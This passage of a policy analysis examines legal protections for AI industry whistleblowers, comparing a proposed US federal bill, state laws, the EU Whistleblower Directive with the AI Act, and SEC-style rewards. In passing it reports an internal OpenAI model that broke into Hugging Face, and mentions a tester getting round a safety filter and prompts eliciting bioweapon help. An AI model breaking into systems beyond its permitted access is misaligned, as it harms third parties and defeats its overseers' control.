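If the company retaliates, she first complains to the Labor Department under the same procedure as the aircraft mechanic. The burden of proof is much the same as in California. If the department hasn't decided within 180 days, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and the company can't force her into arbitration first.

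Before suing, an employee would have to complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure allows 90 days for that complaint. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer limit of six years, or three years from learning the key facts if that is later, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. An employee who waited a year to complain might already have lost her claim.

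### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that the bill looked as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support from both parties and little opposition from industry. It appears not to have advanced since. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, an unofficial tracker, still listed it in a Senate committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

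In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also tried a faster route, offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the two senators submitted an amendment on 24 June and that it was left "on the table", so senators could call it up later.

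The whistleblower protections that Grassley and Coons proposed may never have entered the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 16 June, eight days before they submitted their amendment. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill, which it described as a product of that version and the one the House passed in July. The protections can therefore be in the final text only if the House version contained something similar or the negotiators added them.

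A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) appears to describe the same draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would override state AI laws for three years.

Whistleblowers could lose more than they gained if Congress overrode state law. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 apply to every industry and would probably survive. But if Congress suspended SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy might no longer be breaking any law, and an employee who reported it could lose the protection of section 1102.5 as well. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also override some state laws, although the company has promised to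 rewrite that part, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law.

### What the bill leaves out

Even the bill's supporters worry about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the think tank CARMA, say that no other federal whistleblower law uses it. They fear that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. This may be too pessimistic, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. They also expect companies to point to any response, however cosmetic, and are probably right. If the tester's company had added a filter that she could get round in minutes, its lawyers would say that it had responded.

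The phrase could also hurt someone who reports early. If the tester tells her manager about the problem the day she finds it and loses her job the next morning, the company could argue that she had reported a danger but not a failure to respond to it, since nobody had yet had a chance to respond. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, which would leave the standard that already protects federal employees.

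Sayidali and colleagues identify three other gaps: contracts that deter people before they speak, testers whom the company doesn't pay, and equity.

The bill would stop a company from using an NDA to override a whistleblower's rights, but the company could still write one that seems to forbid reporting. Under its rule against impeding reports, the SEC can penalize a company for the agreement itself. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would need an agency willing to enforce it, and the SEC has since quickly lost interest in enforcing its own.

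The bill doesn't cover unpaid testers because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation, so its researchers would have had no claim under the bill if OpenAI had cut off their access because they were too critical. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the employees of federal contractors, whom Congress protects although the government doesn't employ them. Their proposal still wouldn't cover an academic who tests a public model without an agreement.

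The bill also doesn't say whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which median pay for an engineer at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If back pay means cash alone, doubling it would give her 86% to 112% of her normal total pay for the time she was out of work. That would roughly replace what she lost in that time, but not vested shares that the company cancelled or, unless she returns to the job, shares that would have vested later.

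A whistleblower might persuade a court to count equity as back pay, but a California appeal court has held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the bill that explicitly lists taking back equity as retaliation. That would address threats like OpenAI's, but Congress would also have to define back pay to include shares that would have vested.

Gitau and colleagues propose letting engineers who lose their work visa status through retaliation stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their complaints are pending. An engineer would qualify after a credible showing of retaliation, without having to win her case first.

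### Trade secrets and speculative claims

Bullock and Arnold say the bill protects reports about dangers only if they go to appropriate officials or stay inside the company. This is their answer to companies that could object that a broad law would let employees take their secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also concludes that the bill protects employers' legitimate interests, while covering more people and more kinds of disclosure than SB 53.

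The bill may do too little for whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets. It provides no trade secret immunity, and the existing federal immunity might not apply, because the bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" without making it illegal. As under New York's law, the company couldn't fire the tester for sending an agency her results about a lawful release, but it might still sue her over the secrets. She could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but the bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment", and it is unclear whether a lawsuit fits that description.

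Gitau and colleagues would also protect an employee who went public if earlier reports had failed, if reporting would be futile, or if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information, but that exclusion is too narrow, because the prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon may not be classified.

Another objection is that employees will report vague fears about future models. The word "specific" would probably exclude an employee who thinks the next model will escape human control but has no test result to support this. Some signers of the Right to Warn letter had a similar fear. Excluding such reports would be a real loss, but an agency could do little with them.

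### What European law already does

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who learn of breaches of EU law in certain fields through their work and report them. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. A data annotator at a European outsourcing firm would therefore qualify more easily than one in California. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

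Under the European rules, a worker can go straight to the authorities. She can go public if they don't act in time, usually within three months, or if she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. She isn't liable for breaking an NDA or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. If her employer punishes her, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves it had another reason. The American bill would make her show first that her report contributed to the punishment.

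The directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach of EU law, though conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach. This leaves a smaller gap than in American law because the AI Act regulates some dangers directly. Developers that offer the most capable general models in the EU must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", keep them secure and report serious incidents. A tester in Paris could report that her company was about to release a model without properly reducing the risk of biological weapons. She could do so before the launch because the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen.

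The European rules apply less clearly to internal models, because the AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into Hugging Face, so an employee who had warned about it might have struggled to identify a breach of the Act.

European protection has also arrived slowly. Member states had until December 2021 to put the directive into national law, and in March 2025 the EU's highest court fined five of them, including Germany, for missing the deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing part of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, but not the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

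The same month, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises those companies, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act. People can use any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, so they had to rely mainly on the tool's confidentiality. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, but two of them, Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, are not neutral because they advised the AI Office on it.

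An employee in San Francisco could also report to the AI Office, but European law would probably not protect her job. California's Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, so her employer could argue that a breach of the EU's AI Act doesn't count. Grassley's bill might help if she also described a substantial and specific danger, but it's unclear whether the bill's term "regulatory agency" includes foreign agencies.

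### Would rewards help?

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, according to Debevoise. Bullock and Arnold report that the programme had paid out more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025.

Such an award could make up for lost equity, but few people get one. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people, an average of $5.4 million per recipient but only about $10,000 per tip received. An insider with documents has a much better chance than the average tipster. But an insider who was sure to lose $2 million in unvested equity would still need more than a one in three chance of an average award to break even.

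The total fell to $60 million the following year, when the SEC's annual report to Congress complained about frivolous claims, as Debevoise notes.

Beri and Baker recommend similar percentages for AI whistleblowers and cite economic research that supports rewards. Their own sample consists of people who reported, so it can't show how many more would have come forward for money. The case for rewards is strongest where a clear rule exists. One of their examples is the American ban on exporting certain AI chips to China. A clerk who knows about smuggled shipments has evidence of an obvious violation.

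A reward taken from a penalty can't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no penalty to share. Where there is a penalty, it may be too small. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, so a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 at the SEC's rates, and nothing if the SEC's threshold applied. European fines are large enough, but the directive doesn't give whistleblowers a share. The Commission can fine developers of general models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, so for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a tenth of the maximum fine would be €30 million.

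A government could instead pay a fixed sum for any report that led a company to fix a dangerous model. Someone would then have to judge how dangerous the model had been, and employees would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Which obstacles would remain?

| | Contracts | Equity | Proof of retaliation | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The company can't make her waive her rights, but a vague NDA can still deter her | Unclear | She shows that the report contributed, then the burden shifts | No new office or experts |
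| EU directive and AI Act | She can disclose what is necessary to reveal a breach | Depends on national law | The employer has to disprove retaliation | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| SEC-style rewards | No change | An award could replace lost shares, but only after a penalty | She can collect without proving retaliation | The agency has to understand the case well enough to win it |

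The American bill does least to provide expert judgement. It would let the tester write to any federal regulator or member of Congress, but it wouldn't give them staff who could interpret her results. LawAI argues that a federal law should also create a formal way to report AI risks, such as a hotline or a designated office with experience of handling sensitive information.

Other bills could provide the experts. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues compare, would each create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If Congress passed both that act and Grassley's bill, the tester could show her results to a federal official on site who understood them, and her employer could not lawfully fire her for doing so.
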